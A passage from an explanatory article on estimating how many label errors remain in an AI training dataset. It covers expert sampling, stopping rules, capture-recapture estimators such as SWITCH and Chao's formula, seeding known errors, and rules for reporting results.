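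Guo also gave the human annotator some photographs with known answers, and the annotator missed 4 of the 14 wrong labels among them. Correcting for those misses raises the estimated error rate in ImageNet-A from 10 to 14 per cent, with an interval of 7 to 25. If the experts in the invented case missed errors equally often, their estimate would rise from 357 to about 500.

Using a program for the second check would be cheaper, but a program trained on the labels it is checking may reproduce their mistakes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested such a program on a large set of document pages. The program estimated an error rate of 2 to 6 per cent, whereas seven human annotators, in a review that took about two years, found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8 per cent of the pages. The program caught at most 23 per cent of the wrong labels, because the errors were common and mostly consistent,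 so it had learned to treat them as correct.

### How large a sample, and when to stop

Chung and colleagues object to extrapolating from a small, perfectly cleaned sample. In a list of restaurants with 106 duplicates among 367,653 possible pairs, a 2 per cent sample contains about two duplicates on average. Each duplicate found adds 50 to the estimate, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are in the sample. They also ask how anyone could know that the sample was perfectly clean.

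The interval of 185 to 620 is wide because it accounts for chance in which examples were sampled. It doesn't account for errors the experts miss, so the developer should treat 357 as too low unless the experts also raised false alarms. A larger sample narrows the interval only slowly, since experts would have to read about 4,000 examples to halve its width.

A review that finds no errors also leaves considerable uncertainty about how many remain. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit of a set of security tasks and a second, blind review of a sample of its verdicts. Reviewers found no mistakes in 40 sampled tasks that the audit had passed as free of inconsistencies, but the paper does not treat such a result as an upper limit on the error rate. Even if 7 per cent of the verdicts were wrong, a sample of 40 would contain no mistakes about one time in 18. In the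 invented case, if 1,000 expert readings found no errors, there could still be about 90 errors among the unflagged examples.

A developer who recalculates the interval after every expert verdict and stops when it looks good cannot rely on the stated 95 per cent confidence. One remedy is to fix the sample size in advance. Another, proposed by Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, is to use an interval that stays valid whenever the auditor stops. To estimate the share of wrong labels in 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya to within 2 percentage points, their method needed a median of 603 expert checks, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method that is also valid at any stopping point.

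Some of the saving came from sending experts to the groups of records whose error rate was most uncertain. Targeted searches normally bias an estimate. Lin and colleagues avoid this by giving every unchecked record a known chance of selection and weighting each result by the inverse of that chance. If a suspicious example has a one-in-two chance of selection and an ordinary one has a one-in-fifty chance, an error found in the ordinary one counts 25 times as much. The developer has to record these chances before the experts start. A margin of 2 percentage points would be far too wide for the invented case, since 2 per cent of 30,000 examples is 600.

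### Counting repeat findings

If several reviewers read the same examples independently, the overlap between their findings provides another estimate of how many errors are left. The larger the share of errors that only one reviewer found, the more errors probably remain. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species live in a forest from those they have seen.

The earlier simulation by Chung and colleagues, in which workers look for 100 duplicates, shows how the calculation works. After 100 tasks of 20 random pairs each, the workers have on average found 83 distinct duplicates and made 180 correct marks, and 30 of the duplicates have only one mark. One mark in six is therefore a single finding. The estimator takes that as the chance that the next mark will reveal something new, so the duplicates already found should be about five-sixths of the total:

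83/(1 − 30/180) = 99.6

That leaves an estimated 16.6 errors undiscovered, while the true number is 17. The full formula also corrects for some errors being easier for workers to find than others.

False alarms on 1 per cent of the correct pairs bring the number of distinct findings to 102, with 208 marks and 46 single findings. The estimated total rises to 102/(1 − 46/208), or about 131, and the estimated remainder to 29. (The paper prints 131 as the remainder, but that is the total.)

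Chung and colleagues instead propose an estimator called SWITCH, which tracks the majority vote on each record and treats every record as correct at the start. A switch occurs when the first vote marks a record as wrong or when later votes produce a tie. Each further vote that leaves the new verdict unchanged counts as finding the same switch again. The estimator applies the single-findings formula to switches to predict how many verdicts will still change. If the number of records with a majority verdict of "wrong" has been rising, SWITCH adds the expected changes from right to wrong, and if it has been falling, SWITCH subtracts the expected changes from wrong to right. A single false alarm distorts the estimate less because later reviewers are likely to outvote it.

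The table gives the details of their trials with paid workers, who handled ten records per task.

| List | Items checked | True errors | Workers' mistakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 1,264 pairs | 12 duplicates | Mainly false alarms | Close to the truth sooner than the majority vote |
| Products | 13,022 pairs | 607 duplicates | Mainly missed duplicates | The most accurate of the methods compared |
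| Addresses | 1,000 addresses | 90 malformed | Both kinds | Too high at first, then close to the truth |

On the product list, a simpler correction for false alarms, which ignored errors reported only once, worked reasonably well for about 1,200 tasks, but then its estimate became much too high. Several workers had made the same mistake on a few difficult pairs, so the correction no longer excluded those false alarms. SWITCH avoids this problem only if the majority is eventually right, which it will not be when graders share a faulty guideline. Chung and colleagues also say that SWITCH cannot estimate the number of errors that are very hard to detect.

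A similarity filter had reduced the restaurant list to those 1,264 pairs before anyone read it, and they included only 12 of the 106 duplicates. An estimate based on the filtered pairs covers only what the filter lets through. When a filter is unreliable, Chung and colleagues recommend also giving workers some records from outside the selection. In their experiments, it worked well to draw about one in ten of the workers' records from there.

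Later work has turned a related formula into a rule for when to stop searching. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, let five programs independently suggest documents that might be relevant to a medical or scientific review, and a person judged each one. In their example, 500 judgements turned up 92 relevant documents. One program alone had suggested 40 of them, and exactly two had suggested another 33. The formula squares the number of single findings and divides by twice the number of double findings, so it predicts

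40²/(2 × 33) ≈ 24

more documents and a total of 116. The true total was 120, and the 95 per cent interval ran from 103 to 145. When some documents are harder to find than others, the formula gives a lower bound on the total. Bron and colleagues therefore offer a cautious version of the rule, which stops the search only when the upper limit of the interval shows that enough has been found. The 92 documents were 79 per cent of the estimated total but only 63 per cent of the upper limit.

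Their five programs did not influence one another, but they all relied on the same human judgement. In data review, people who share training and guidelines tend to miss the same errors, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine selections of research records, made by people and by language models. Of the 316 relevant records, 175 appeared in at least eight selections and only seven appeared in just one. If a record counts as one finding for each selection that included it, those seven made up fewer than one in 200 findings, so the formula would indicate that almost nothing was missing. As the paper points out, such overlap cannot be used to count the records that every selection missed.

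Disagreement over what counts as a fault has the opposite effect. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) applied such a formula to reviewers' criticisms of scientific papers. A paper's reviewers raised 27 distinct issues between them, and 81 per cent of the issues each came from only one reviewer. The formula gave an estimate of about 90 issues in total for a typical paper. Some of the missing issues are presumably serious flaws and others matters of taste, and a count of the issues raised by only one reviewer doesn't distinguish between them.

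### Planting errors

A developer can also put known errors into the data and see how many the reviewers catch. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) traces the idea to Mills, who in 1972 had one member of a software team plant errors for another to find. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors and find 90 real ones, the developer assumes they caught 60 per cent of the real errors too. The total is then 150 real errors, of which 60 remain.

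The calculation works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If reviewers catch only 30 per cent of real errors, the same 90 discoveries imply a total of 300, with 210 remaining. The spreadsheet paper argues that people cannot easily invent mistakes like the ones they make without noticing. It cites earlier research in which planting gave good estimates for easily found errors but failed for difficult ones. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) expresses doubt that anyone could match the difficulty of real faults in an AI system for recognising images.

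*Mutation Analysis* (2022) is more favourable to planted errors. In mutation analysis, a program makes many small changes to software, and engineers see how many the tests detect. The paper cites evidence that these changes resemble real bugs, and that software whose tests catch more of them has fewer bugs found later. This is a good reason to use planted errors to compare two sets of tests. It is a weaker basis for estimating how many real errors remain, because a detector that catches more planted and real errors may still catch them at different rates.

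The problem is harder with approved training examples, because every real error left in them has already got past at least one reviewer. Most reviewers would immediately catch a reversed label on an obvious comparison, so the developer would do better to plant real errors that experts found in similar data, with their original wrong labels. The developer could use the 12 from the expert sample, although 12 is too few for a precise catch rate. The developer must plant errors only in the reviewers' copy and record them in the log so that none reaches the training set.

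### Deciding what to report

The developer should set the rules for reporting before the first round, including how many remaining errors it will tolerate. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose whichever estimate allows training to begin. The table lists suggested rules.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Discoveries fall in every batch, and the projection lies inside the experts' interval | Report the experts' interval, with the projection beside it |
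| The experts' lower limit is above the projection | Report the experts' interval and reopen the review with a stronger detector |
| Several expert findings have the same cause | Search the whole dataset for that cause |
| The upper limit exceeds the tolerated number | Reopen the review, or have experts read a larger sample |
| Discoveries are steady or rising, or the reviewers or guidelines changed partway through | Do not extrapolate from the curve |
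| Most findings come from one reviewer and others dispute them | Settle the definition of an error before estimating |

In the invented case, the experts' lower limit of 185 is well above 105, so the developer should report a range of 185 to 620 and reopen the review. Having the same people review all three batches again would find about 53 errors if the halving continued, but would probably miss most of the errors the experts noticed. More expert readings, or better instructions based on the 12 findings, would be a better use of the money.

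If the experts had found 4 errors instead of 12, the estimate would have been 119, close to the projection, with an interval of roughly 30 to 300. A developer willing to tolerate 400 errors could stop at that point. With 12 errors found, the central estimate of 357 is still below 400, but the true number could plausibly be over 600, so the developer could not stop.

After reopening the review, the developer draws a new random sample for the experts, because the old sample no longer represents the dataset once the findings from it have guided the search.

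A count also gives every error the same weight. The Kenyan records that Lin and colleagues studied help determine conservation payments. The submitted labels gave a biodiversity score of 8.16, while the corrected labels gave 4.94. Mistaking cattle for a lion adds a rare species to the record and can raise the score considerably, whereas confusing two common species may hardly affect it. For the same reason, developers should separately report any errors that would teach a model something harmful, even if there are few of them.

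A developer who declines to extrapolate from the curve can still report the number of errors found, the number of readings behind that count and the number left undecided. If experts have read a random sample, their interval is also usable, because it does not depend on whether discoveries were slowing down. The same applies to a batch with only one round and no comparable batches. The 50 errors found in it could be nearly all of its errors or a small fraction of them, and only a second round or a random sample can narrow that range.
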